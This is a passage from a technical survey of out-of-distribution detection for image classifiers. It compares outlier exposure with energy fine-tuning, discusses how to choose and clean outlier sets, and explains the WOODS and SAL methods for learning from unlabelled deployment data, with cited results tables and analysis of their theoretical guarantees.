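After outlier exposure, MSP depends on doubt between the known classes as well as on how common an input is in the ID data compared with the outliers. Suppose there are ten classes, with λ = 0.5 and the CIFAR-10 margins. An ID picture that could equally be a cat or a dog, and that never occurs among the outliers, gets an MSP of 0.5 and an energy of −23. An unmistakable truck that is equally common in both sets gets an MSP of 0.70 and an energy of −14. MSP ranks the truck as more familiar, while energy correctly ranks the cat-or-dog picture as more familiar. The old objection that MSP confuses doubt with unfamiliarity therefore still applies after outlier exposure.

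In practice this difference may matter little. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analysed a range of methods that train on outliers and concluded that many estimate combinations of the same few quantities. A simple binary discriminator between ID data and outliers that shared its network with the classifier did about as well as OE. When they trained the methods in the same way, all of them performed similarly.

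If an input resembles neither the ID data nor the outliers, p_in and p_out are both practically zero, so neither loss sets a target for it. The network's output for such an input depends on how the network generalises, which is why the choice of outliers matters so much.

### The comparison from 2020

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same WideResNet with both losses, for 10 epochs (passes through the ID training data). The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives FPR95.

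| OOD set | CIFAR-10, OE (%) | CIFAR-10, energy (%) | CIFAR-100, OE (%) | CIFAR-100, energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 12.94 | 5.34 | 61.11 | 57.01 |
| SVHN | 4.36 | 1.04 | 65.91 | 28.97 |
| Places365 | 19.07 | 9.00 | 57.92 | 51.23 |
| LSUN, cropped | 2.89 | 1.67 | 21.92 | 16.04 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 5.59 | 1.25 | 69.36 | 64.83 |
| iSUN | 6.32 | 1.60 | 72.39 | 67.23 |
| Average | 8.53 | 3.32 | 58.10 | 47.55 |

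Both losses did much better than the post-hoc energy score, which had averaged 33.01% on CIFAR-10 and 73.60% on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 network fine-tuned with the energy loss still accepted nearly half of the OOD images, and OE did worse on CIFAR-100 than the Mahalanobis score (54.04%), which didn't use this outlier set. Fine-tuning raised the classification error on CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 24.04% to 24.30% with OE and 24.58% with the energy loss.

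Energy fine-tuning had a lower FPR95 than OE on all twelve pairs of datasets. Its average lead of 10.55 points on CIFAR-100 depends heavily on SVHN, which accounts for 58% of it. Over the other five sets, the lead averages 5.3 points. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. The OE network also used softmax confidence as its score, while the other network used energy, so some of the lead may come from the score rather than the training.

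### The lead disappears in 2022

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, introduced WOODS, a method for learning from mixed data. Their paper also contains a rerun of the older comparison. In one of their settings, the auxiliary data consist entirely of outliers (a mixing ratio π of 1), which is the situation that OE and energy fine-tuning assume. They tested on the same OOD sets as in 2020 except iSUN. Here are the average FPR95 figures over those five sets, calculated from the two papers' individual results:

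| Average FPR95 (%) | OE, 2020 | Energy, 2020 | OE, 2022 | Energy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five sets | 9.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, five sets | 55.2 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100, without SVHN | 52.6 | 47.3 | 44.6 | 44.5 |

In 2022 OE was slightly ahead on both ID datasets. Most of the change from 2020 was again on SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, energy fine-tuning's FPR95 on SVHN rose from 28.97% in 2020 to 56.40% in 2022, while OE's fell from 65.91% to 46.45%. Without SVHN, the two methods were level on CIFAR-100, and energy fine-tuning was half a point ahead on CIFAR-10.

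The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the change:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 300K Random Images, a subset of it |
| ID training images | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Epochs of fine-tuning | 10 | 50 |
| Outliers per batch of 128 ID images | 256 | 128 |
| Weight of the energy penalty | 0.1 | the best of 0.1, 1 and 5 |
| Results | one run | averages with standard errors |

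If an epoch is one pass through the ID images, the 2020 network processed roughly a million outliers, nearly all of them different. The 2022 network processed about 1.25 million, but its outlier set had only 300,000 images, so each was used about four times. The 2022 network also took about two and a half times as many training steps, which might help OE. In an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from the start raised fewer false alarms than one trained with them only in a short fine-tuning phase, and it had a lower classification error rate (4.26% instead of 5.27%).

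Neither paper isolates any of these factors. SVHN results also vary a lot from run to run, as they did for VOS. In 2022 the standard error for energy fine-tuning on SVHN was 4.0 points with CIFAR-100 as ID data. I think that the two losses are about equally good on clean outliers, and that the 2020 lead depended on the set-up. That agrees with Bitterwolf and colleagues. Yixuan Li worked on both papers, so the later figures don't come from a rival group with an interest in overturning the earlier ones.

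If OE and energy fine-tuning perform equally well, OE is somewhat easier to use because it has one setting to tune (λ) instead of three (a weight and two margins).

### Choosing the outliers

Nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs a system will meet, so training on one set of outliers has to improve detection of other kinds too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on artificial outliers generalises poorly. When they used ID images with added noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network trained alongside the classifier helped a little, raising average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Subsequent fine-tuning on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

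The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues used different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. Ten classes gave 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, and adding more classes brought almost no gain. Using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. But when the outliers came from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, cutting the sample to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference.

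The outliers needn't resemble the OOD inputs that turn up later, at least when those inputs are far from the ID data. They do much less for inputs close to it, as these AUROC figures from Hendrycks and colleagues show:

| ID data | Training outliers | Test OOD data | MSP before OE (%) | MSP after OE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | Icons and emojis | 96.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
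| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

A house-number classifier fine-tuned with pictures of natural scenes as outliers learned to reject emojis. But a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, fine-tuned with outliers from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, could still barely detect when a scene was of a new kind. A large, general collection of outliers therefore does not guarantee a useful detector for near-OOD inputs such as new kinds of scene.

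Outliers that are too different from the ID data can also be a problem, because the network may learn only a superficial cue that separates the two training sets, such as the formatting of a text. Hendrycks and colleagues got significantly better results on text after they processed the outliers to look more like the ID data.

In an example with images, Wu and colleagues used KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, as ID data and tested whether the detector could reject the handwritten digits of MNIST. Without outliers, energy had an AUROC of 89.6%. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 photographs raised it to 91.4%, and fine-tuning on EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, raised it to 99.8%. The EMNIST result is optimistic because EMNIST closely resembles the test data. It shows how much an operator can gain by knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Without that knowledge,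 Wu and colleagues reached 98.6% by using distorted KMNIST images as outliers, which required no external data and worked better than the photographs.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane reported in *Large Image Datasets* that its labels included slurs and that it contained offensive pictures. Later work on CIFAR often uses 300K Random Images instead, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues did. The withdrawal makes the 2020 experiments hard to repeat exactly, which is one more reason not to compare their figures directly with newer ones.

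### Outlier mining

Most pictures in a large outlier collection soon become easy for the network, and further training on them teaches it little. Outlier mining concentrates on the others. A typical procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Score a large sample of outliers with the current network and keep the ones that it finds hardest to tell from ID data.
2. Train on those for a while, then draw and score a new sample.

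Chen, Li and colleagues used a version of this in *Informative Outlier Matters* (2020). Liu and colleagues describe the method as training selectively on outliers with uncertain scores. It improved detection of both ordinary OOD images and ones an adversary had altered to fool the detector.

The energy penalty already has some of the effect of mining outliers. An outlier whose energy is above m_out adds nothing to the penalty, and for the rest, the gradient with respect to the energy grows in proportion to the distance from the margin. OE's term has no such cut-off and keeps pushing the predicted probabilities until they are exactly uniform.

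Mining has drawbacks, however. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the network got better at detecting the hardest OOD inputs but slightly worse at detecting simple ones like random noise. Mining is also risky if the collection isn't clean, because it selects the outliers that look most like ID data, and these would include any ID images that slipped in by mistake.

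### Keeping ID data out of the outliers

Both losses treat every image in the outlier set as OOD. If the set for a CIFAR-10 classifier contains trucks, which are one of the CIFAR-10 classes, the network is trained to score some trucks as in-distribution and others as OOD, though nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups.

The formula for the ideal energy can be used to estimate the harm from ID data in the outlier set. If a fraction c of the set is ID data, the best energy for an input that comes only from the ID distribution rises from m_in to (m_in + c × m_out) / (1 + c). With margins of −23 and −5, that is −21.4 if a tenth of the set is ID data and −17.0 if half of it is. True outliers stay at −5, so the gap shrinks from 18 to 12 in the second case. With unlimited data, these ID inputs would still have lower energy than true outliers. But a real network learns from a limited number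 of images and can memorise individual ones, and a narrower gap leaves less room for error.

Researchers therefore clean their outlier sets. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture from 80 Million Tiny Images that also appears in CIFAR, and removed the images of the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from ImageNet-22K. A program can remove known pictures, but to find new pictures of known classes, someone has to look at them or build another classifier. Removing the CIFAR pictures, for example, would leave any other photographs of cats and trucks in the collection. OE worked well anyway, which suggests that it tolerates a small amount of contamination.

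Checking 300,000 images by hand would take 83 hours at one second per image, and the checker would have to keep up to a hundred classes in mind. In medicine or industrial inspection, only a specialist may be able to tell a known condition or fault from a new one. Wu and colleagues point out that good external datasets are scarce in these fields, and that those that people find tend to contain quite a few ID samples. Each change to the classifier's list of classes would also require another check, since a former outlier may belong to a newly added class.

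Katz-Samuels and colleagues add that even a clean set, collected in advance, may be a poor match for the inputs the system receives in deployment. Inputs collected during deployment match much better and take almost no effort to collect, but they are unlabelled and usually contain a large share of ID data, so it isn't safe to treat them all as outliers in either loss.

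## Learning from mixed data under constraints: WOODS

WOODS, short for "Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision", trains a network on labelled ID data and on unsorted inputs that a deployed system has received, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues call wild data. The network learns to reject as many wild inputs as it can while still accepting nearly all labelled ID inputs. Under that constraint, it can reject many wild inputs only by finding the OOD ones.

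### The contamination model

The method assumes that each wild input comes from an OOD distribution with probability π and from the ID distribution otherwise:

P_wild = (1 − π) × P_in + π × P_out

Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model, and π is the mixing ratio. WOODS doesn't need to know π, but it does need π to be above zero. The model leads directly to an identity that holds for any detector:

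share of wild data accepted = (1 − π) × ID acceptance + π × FPR

Measuring FPR, the share of OOD inputs accepted, requires labelled OOD inputs. Without them, an operator can still measure the shares of wild and ID inputs accepted. If the ID share stays at 95%, the first term on the right is constant, so the detector that accepts the fewest wild inputs also has the lowest FPR.

When π is small, FPR is hard to infer from the share of wild data accepted. The table shows this share at 95% ID acceptance for FPRs of 33% (about what the plain energy score achieves on CIFAR-10) and 5%.

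| π | Wild data accepted, FPR 33% | Wild data accepted, FPR 5% | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33.0% | 5.0% | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 50.0% | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 88.8% | 86.0% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 91.9% | 90.5% | 1.4 |

At π = 0.1, a very large improvement in the detector lowers the acceptance rate on wild data by less than three points. With 1,000 wild inputs, the measured acceptance rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which corresponds to 11 points of FPR, so chance alone can hide much of the improvement.

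A detector can also lower its acceptance of wild data by rejecting ID inputs. At π = 0.1, letting ID acceptance fall from 95% to 92% lowers wild acceptance by 2.7 points, almost as much as cutting FPR from 33% to 5%. WOODS therefore has to control ID acceptance closely during training.

The identity also relies on the familiar part of the wild data having the same distribution as the labelled data. Suppose that trucks make up 10% of the labelled images but 20% of the familiar images in deployment. At π = 0.1, trucks are then 1.8 times as common in the wild data as in the labelled data. If the two distributions were the same, only OOD inputs that look like trucks could produce this excess, so training would favour rejecting trucks. The detector could reject half of them and still accept 95% of the labelled images. New lighting or a new camera could cause the same kind of error. The WOODS experiments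 avoid this problem because the labelled images and the familiar wild images are random halves of the same dataset.

### From novelty detection to WOODS

The idea comes from Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, which expands a 2009 conference paper by Scott and Blanchard, *Novelty detection*. They showed that the best way to separate ID data from wild data is also the best way to separate ID data from OOD data. Let p_in(x), p_out(x) and p_wild(x) be how common an input x is in each distribution. Dividing the contamination model by p_in(x) gives

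p_wild(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector for a given rate of ID rejection rejects the inputs with the highest p_out / p_in. The ratio on the left increases with p_out / p_in, so it ranks inputs in the same order. At π = 0.1, for example, it is 0.9 for an input that never occurs in the OOD data, 1.0 for one that is equally common in both distributions, and 1.9 for one that is ten times as common in the OOD data.

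The usual alternative is to use only ID data and reject inputs from regions where such data are rare. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if novel inputs are spread evenly over the region that ID data occupy. A single novel input in a dense part of that region will look like ID data. But if many novel inputs fall there, the wild data will be denser in that part than they would be with ID inputs alone, and a detector trained on both datasets can learn to reject inputs from it.

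Their theorem also gives the cost of an imperfect solution. If the detector accepts more wild data than the best possible detector, or rejects more ID data than the limit allows, its FPR can exceed the best possible value by

(excess wild acceptance + (1 − π) × excess ID rejection) / π

At π = 0.1, one point of each allows an excess FPR of up to 19 points.

Blanchard and colleagues tested the idea on 18 small benchmark datasets, using density estimates instead of neural networks. They also tried a hybrid that adds evenly spread artificial points to the unlabelled data, so that the detector still has something to reject when there are few real novelties. Averaging their individual results gives these AUROC figures, where the hybrid adds half as many artificial points as there are unlabelled inputs:

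| π | Trained on ID and unlabelled data (%) | Hybrid (%) | ID data only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 71.6 |
| 0.2 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 71.6 |
| 0.1 | 69.8 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| 0 | 51.0 | 69.8 | 71.6 |

At π = 0.1, learning from the mixture did slightly worse on average than ignoring it. The datasets were small, and at that ratio some of the unlabelled samples contained fewer than ten novelties. At π = 0, both samples come from the same distribution and the detector can do no better than chance. An operator who is unsure whether the wild data contain any OOD inputs therefore needs a fallback such as the hybrid.

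It is possible to check that π is above zero, at least in principle. Since FPR can't be negative, the identity implies that

π ≥ 1 − (share of wild data accepted) / (ID acceptance)

If a detector accepts 95% of ID data and 86.0% of wild data, π must be at least 9.5%, apart from sampling error. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method can give a useful upper limit on π without further assumptions, because some OOD examples may be almost impossible to distinguish from ID data.

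This problem is closely related to positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from labelled examples of one class, here the ID data, and an unlabelled mixture of two. Some older positive-unlabelled algorithms pick out unlabelled examples that probably belong to the other class, train a classifier on them, and repeat the process. Blanchard and colleagues call these algorithms heuristic and sensitive to the first choice of examples. Other algorithms need to model the probability of each class and to know or estimate π. Capping one error rate while minimising the other requires neither. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) describes how the same constrained problem can also be used to estimate the proportions of the mixture.

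### The constrained problem

Blanchard and colleagues considered only the detector. Katz-Samuels and colleagues train a neural network to classify ID inputs at the same time, which adds a second constraint. WOODS aims to solve this problem:

- Minimise the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts.
- Reject at most a share α of the labelled ID inputs.
- Keep the classification error on labelled ID inputs at or below a limit τ.

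In the experiments, α is 0.05. The second constraint matters because the detector's energy score comes from the classifier's logits, so training that changes the energies also changes the classifier's weights.

The detector accepts an input if its energy is below zero and rejects it if the energy is above zero. A count of accepted inputs changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. WOODS replaces the count with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that runs from 0 to 1:

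soft acceptance of x = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × E(x)))

Soft rejection is one minus this value. The number w controls how steep the curve is, and the network learns it during training. The paper's formula allows any w, but w has to be negative to match the stated rule. For an energy of −10, which the rule accepts, w = −1 gives a soft acceptance of 0.99995 and w = 1 gives 0.00005. A positive w would train the network to give ID images higher energies than OOD images, the reverse of the order it starts with. In their conference slides, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the score as "higher for ID samples", which suggests that they meant the negative energy, for which w should be positive.

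The size of w matters too. Here are the soft acceptances of the CIFAR-10 picture and the SVHN house number from the earlier example:

| Picture | Energy | Soft acceptance, w = −1 | Soft acceptance, w = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | −11.19 | 0.99999 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (OOD) | −7.11 | 0.9992 | 0.67 |

With w = −1, both pictures lie on the flat part of the curve. The house number, which the detector wrongly accepts, would therefore have almost no effect on training if it were among the wild data. With w = −0.1, it would have about 27 times as much effect. But the ID picture would then count as 25% rejected, well above the 5% limit, and its energy would have to fall to about −29 to meet it.

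The flat part of the sigmoid may help when most wild inputs are ID. The energy fine-tuning loss has its largest gradients on the outliers with the lowest energies, and when wild data serve as the outliers, these are mostly ID images. The sigmoid loss has very small gradients on such images once the network confidently classifies them as ID. This could explain some of the results below, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues did not test it separately.

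### The training algorithm

WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, an established technique that turns a problem with constraints into a series of problems without them. Each constraint gets a penalty that depends on its excess u, meaning the amount by which the measured value is above the limit. A negative u means that there is room to spare. The penalty is

ψ(u, λ) = λu + (β/2)u² if βu + λ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

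The multiplier λ and the penalty weight β both change during training. In the second case the penalty doesn't depend on u, so a constraint satisfied by a large enough margin doesn't affect the network's weights.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from a network already trained to classify ID data. Choose starting values of λ and β for each constraint.
2. Draw 128 labelled ID images and 128 wild images. Compute the average soft acceptance of the wild images, the average soft rejection of the ID images and the average classification loss.
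3. Add the penalties for the two constraints to the average soft acceptance of the wild images. Take a gradient step on the network's weights and on w to reduce this total.
4. Repeat the previous two steps for one epoch. Then adjust each λ in proportion to the derivative of the total with respect to that λ. This raises λ if the constraint is violated and lowers it if there is room to spare.
5. If a measured value is still more than 0.05 above its limit, multiply that constraint's β by a factor γ.
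6. Continue for the chosen number of epochs.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried 1.1 and 1.5 for γ, and step sizes of 0.1, 1 and 2 for λ. They set τ to twice the classification loss of the original network. The fourth step of the printed algorithm takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This must be a misprint, since the general method earlier in the paper takes it with respect to λ.

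The penalty grows with the excess at a rate of λ + βu. By the identity, rejecting one more percentage point of ID data lowers wild acceptance by 1 − π points, so at π = 0.1 this rate has to be at least 0.9. If it were fixed below 0.9, the network could reduce its total loss by rejecting everything.

Suppose that the network softly rejects 15% of ID images, so that the excess u is 0.10, and that λ = 0 and β = 1. The marginal penalty on u, λ + βu, is 0.10. At the end of the epoch, a step size of 1 raises λ to 0.10. Because u is above the tolerance, the algorithm also multiplies β by γ = 1.5, giving 1.5. The marginal penalty for the same excess is now 0.25. It keeps rising in later epochs until rejecting more ID images no longer lowers the overall objective. The algorithm can therefore find a suitable penalty without knowing π.

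The neural-network version only approximates the original method, because it estimates the excess from one batch at a time. If 5% of ID images fall clearly on the wrong side of zero, the rejection rate in a batch of 128 typically varies by about two percentage points. Because the penalty curves upwards, this variation makes the average batch penalty at least as large as the true penalty. The method's usual theory also assumes convex functions, which have no misleading local minima, but the losses of deep networks are not convex.

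### What the theory guarantees

Proposition 3.1 in the WOODS paper extends the result of Blanchard and colleagues to the sigmoid. The extension works because soft acceptance and soft rejection always add up to one, so the identity holds exactly for the smooth versions as well. The proposition covers a classifier with two classes, trained on n labelled ID inputs and m wild inputs. If the weights solve the constrained problem on those inputs, up to a small tolerance, then with high probability:

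- The soft FPR is at most the best achievable value plus c₁ × (ε_n + ε_m) / π.
- The soft rejection of ID inputs is at most α + c₂ × ε_n.
- The classification loss is at most τ + c₃ × ε_n.

The three c's are constants. Each ε has two parts. The first is the sampling error, √(2 ln(6/δ) / k) for k inputs, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The second is twice the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks being considered could fit random labels.

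The sampling error alone can make the first bound very loose. With 25,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, this error is about 0.02 for each sample. If c₁ were 1, the bound would allow an FPR 4 percentage points above the best achievable value at π = 1, 39 points above it at π = 0.1 and 78 points above it at π = 0.05. An operator would need a hundred times as much data to make the bound as tight at π = 0.1 as it is at π = 1, because the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs.

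The complexity term is a bigger problem for deep networks. A large network can fit random labels almost perfectly, so its complexity doesn't shrink as the dataset grows and the bound becomes uninformative. Such a network could memorise which familiar images are in the labelled set and which are in the wild set, then reject the wild ones without learning anything about OOD inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that their training limits the network's complexity. They use weight decay, start from a trained classifier with a small learning rate, and require the network to classify well, which they conjecture also regularises the detector. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't restore the guarantee.

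The proposition also assumes that training finds the best solution to the constrained problem, which the augmented Lagrangian method can't guarantee for a deep network. The proposition applies only to OOD inputs from the same distribution as those in the wild data.

The theory also doesn't explain why WOODS should do better than energy fine-tuning on the same mixture. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the energy after fine-tuning would increase steadily with p_wild / p_in, so it would also rank inputs in the optimal order. Any advantage of WOODS must come from how the two losses behave with limited data and real networks.

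### Results when the OOD source stays the same

Katz-Samuels and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the stationary setting, the OOD inputs at test time come from the same source as those in the wild data. In the non-stationary setting, they come from a different source.

For the stationary tests, they made the wild mixture by combining half of the CIFAR training images with images from one OOD set, such as SVHN, and tested on other images from that OOD set. They used the remaining 25,000 CIFAR images as labelled ID data. They also ran OE and energy fine-tuning on the same data, using the whole wild mixture as the outliers.

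They also tested a variant called WOODS-alt, which doesn't use the energy. It adds a small detection network with 300 hidden units that takes the classifier's last hidden layer as input and produces one OOD score. The training algorithm is the same, but a hinge loss replaces the sigmoid. The proof of Proposition 3.1 doesn't apply directly to this loss, because the hinge terms for acceptance and rejection don't add up to a constant.

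The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and π = 0.1, averaged over five runs. The last row is classification accuracy, which was 75.96% before fine-tuning.

| OOD set | OE (%) | Energy fine-tuning (%) | WOODS (%) | WOODS-alt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.57 | 1.47 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.93 | 2.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| LSUN, cropped | 3.83 | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Textures | 27.89 | 37.26 | 17.92 | 9.12 |
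| Places365 | 60.24 | 54.67 | 37.90 | 29.58 |
| Average | 18.89 | 19.72 | 11.53 | 7.80 |
| Accuracy | 71.65 | 73.46 | 74.79 | 75.22 |

WOODS had a lower FPR95 than OE and energy fine-tuning on every set, and WOODS-alt did even better. Textures and Places365 account for 88% of WOODS's lead over OE. On the other three sets, all four methods had an FPR95 close to zero.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also emphasise that WOODS's average FPR95 is 48.10 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis score, the best method by that measure that used no wild data. Most of that gain comes from the wild data. OE, which wrongly treats every wild image as an outlier, already improves on Mahalanobis by 40.74 points, and WOODS's constrained training adds the other 7.36.

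OE also lost 4.3 points of classification accuracy, while WOODS lost 1.2. This makes sense, since OE trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on all wild images, and nine out of ten of those images are in-distribution.

The order was similar on CIFAR-10, where the average FPR95 was 7.38% for OE, 8.52% for energy fine-tuning, 3.77% for WOODS and 2.76% for WOODS-alt. WOODS kept the original accuracy of 94.84%.

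### Results when the OOD source changes

For the non-stationary tests, the OOD part of the wild data came from 300K Random Images, the varied collection of web pictures that served as clean outliers in the previous section. The test sets were the same five as before. Here are the average FPR95 figures on CIFAR-100, calculated from the individual results:

| π | OE (%) | Energy fine-tuning (%) | WOODS (%) |
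|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.4 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| 0.1 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.2 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| 0.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.6 |

At π = 0.1, WOODS still had the lowest FPR95, but it accepted more than half of the OOD images, compared with 11.53% in the stationary tests. Without any wild data, the plain energy score had an average FPR95 of 72.1% on the same five sets, and the Mahalanobis score averaged 59.6%. WOODS was only about five points better than the best post-hoc score in this experiment, and OE was worse than the plain energy score.

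WOODS's advantage shrinks as the proportion of outliers in the wild data (π) rises. When the wild data contained only outliers (π = 1.0), WOODS did slightly worse than OE and matched energy fine-tuning. On this evidence, an operator who already has a clean, well-matched set of outliers gains nothing from WOODS.

The variety of the OOD data seems to contribute at least as much as the change of source to the increase in FPR95 from 11.53% to 54.3%. The same experiments include a stationary test on held-out pictures from 300K Random Images, where WOODS had an FPR95 of 55.5% at π = 0.1, slightly worse than its average on the five unfamiliar sets. House numbers all look alike, so a few thousand examples are enough to learn what they have in common. A random collection of web pictures has no such common feature, and some of the pictures probably resemble CIFAR-100 classes. The 11.53% is a fair guide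 only for a deployment in which most unfamiliar inputs are of one recognisable kind.

Results also differ greatly between the unfamiliar sets. At π = 0.1, the FPR95 of WOODS was 15.0% on cropped LSUN but 71.7% on SVHN. With clean outliers, WOODS still had an FPR95 of 62.1% on SVHN, compared with 46.5% for OE.

CIFAR-10 was much easier. At π = 0.1, the non-stationary averages were 17.9% for OE, 13.3% for energy fine-tuning and 9.6% for WOODS. With clean outliers, WOODS and OE were both at about 5%.

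Katz-Samuels and colleagues did not publish a table of results for WOODS-alt in the non-stationary setting. They expected it to do worse than WOODS in that setting and report that it did in some experiments. They explain that the energy score already detects many OOD inputs before fine-tuning, whereas a new detection head starts out no better than random guessing and learns only from the OOD inputs in the wild data. WOODS-alt is therefore the better choice if the OOD source is stable, but risky if new kinds of input are likely to appear.

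The way the experiments simulate wild data may also make the results look better than they would in practice. For each batch, the program drew each wild image from the OOD set with probability π. If an epoch is one pass through the labelled ID images, 50 epochs at π = 0.1 involve about 125,000 draws from a pool of roughly 200,000 OOD images. A real system would have to log about 1.25 million inputs to collect that many. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tuned the methods on known OOD images, which an operator with only wild data wouldn't have.

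### How failed training shows

An operator can monitor whether the constraints are met during training. Katz-Samuels and colleagues plotted the soft rejection rate for ID images and found that it fell to within the tolerance of its limit, α. The tolerance was 0.05, the same as α, so the check would still pass if the detector softly rejected 10% of ID images. If the rate stays above that level while β keeps growing, training has failed to satisfy the constraint.

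A low acceptance rate on wild data doesn't show that training has succeeded, because a network that rejects everything achieves it too. The difference between the two acceptance rates is more useful. From the identity,

ID acceptance − share of wild data accepted = π × (ID acceptance − FPR)

At π = 0.1 and 95% ID acceptance, this difference is 6.2 points for an FPR of 33% and 9.0 points for an FPR of 5%. It is zero if the detector rejects everything, accepts everything or guesses at random. An operator can compute it without OOD labels or knowing π, although a shift in the ID inputs would also change it. Both rates have to come from images the network did not train on. If the difference is much larger on the training images than on new ones, the network has probably memorised which images belong to the wild set.

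Falling classification accuracy is another warning sign. The constraint limits the classification loss, not the error rate, so accuracy can fall before the constraint has any effect. Accuracy should be measured on held-out labelled ID images.

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested WOODS on photographs of apple leaves with five labels, four for diseases and one for healthy leaves. The wild data contained 1,505 leaf photographs and 1,600 pictures of other things, so π was about 0.5. The OOD test sets came from other sources, so the test is non-stationary. Training became unstable when Shah scaled constrained optimisation to this moderate-sized dataset, and Shah notes that earlier papers hardly mention such problems. The table gives AUROC on each OOD set and balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the five classes.

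| Method | Cars (%) | Textures (%) | Flowers (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| OE, clean outliers | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning, clean outliers | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| WOODS, wild data | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 91.6 |

WOODS detected OOD images much better than MSP but had the lowest classification accuracy of the four methods. OE and energy fine-tuning had the advantage that the outliers among the 1,600 pictures were already separated out, so the table doesn't show how they would have done with the mixture. It does show how much sorted data can help. On flowers, the OOD set closest to the leaves, energy fine-tuning with clean outliers had an AUROC 19 points higher than WOODS.

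## Filtering outliers first, then training a detector: SAL

SAL, short for "Separate And Learn", picks out the wild inputs that are probably OOD before it trains a detector, a step WOODS doesn't have. In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) use the classifier's loss gradients to find these inputs, which they call candidate outliers. They then train a detector to separate the candidates from the labelled ID data.

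Blanchard and colleagues had objected that older algorithms of this kind were heuristic. Du and colleagues try to answer that objection by proving limits on how often the filter makes mistakes.

### The procedure

The gradient of the loss on an input is a list with one number per weight. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on that input would change if the weight increased. SAL works as follows:

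1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every labelled input and average them. This average is the reference gradient.
3. For each wild input, treat the network's predicted class as the true label and compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Subtract the reference gradient from each wild gradient.
5. Find the direction v, a vector of length one, along which these differences have the largest sum of squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds the differences.
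6. Score each wild input by its squared projection on v.
7. Choose a threshold T so that, for example, 95% of the labelled ID inputs score below it. The wild inputs that score above T are the candidate outliers.
8. Add a linear layer with a single output to the classifier's last hidden layer. Train it to give positive values to labelled ID inputs and negative values to candidate outliers, while the network continues to learn the ID classes.

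In symbols, the score of a wild input with gradient g is

τ = ((g − reference gradient) · v)²

SAL uses the score only to choose training data. It does not train the detector on wild inputs that score below T. In deployment, the detector's output determines whether an input is accepted.

In the main experiments, Du and colleagues filtered the wild inputs separately for each class, using a reference gradient for each class and a direction v for each predicted class. They used the gradients of only one layer, which keeps the computation small. For a network with 128 features and 100 classes, the last layer has 12,800 weights, so the gradients of 10,000 wild inputs take up about half a gigabyte.

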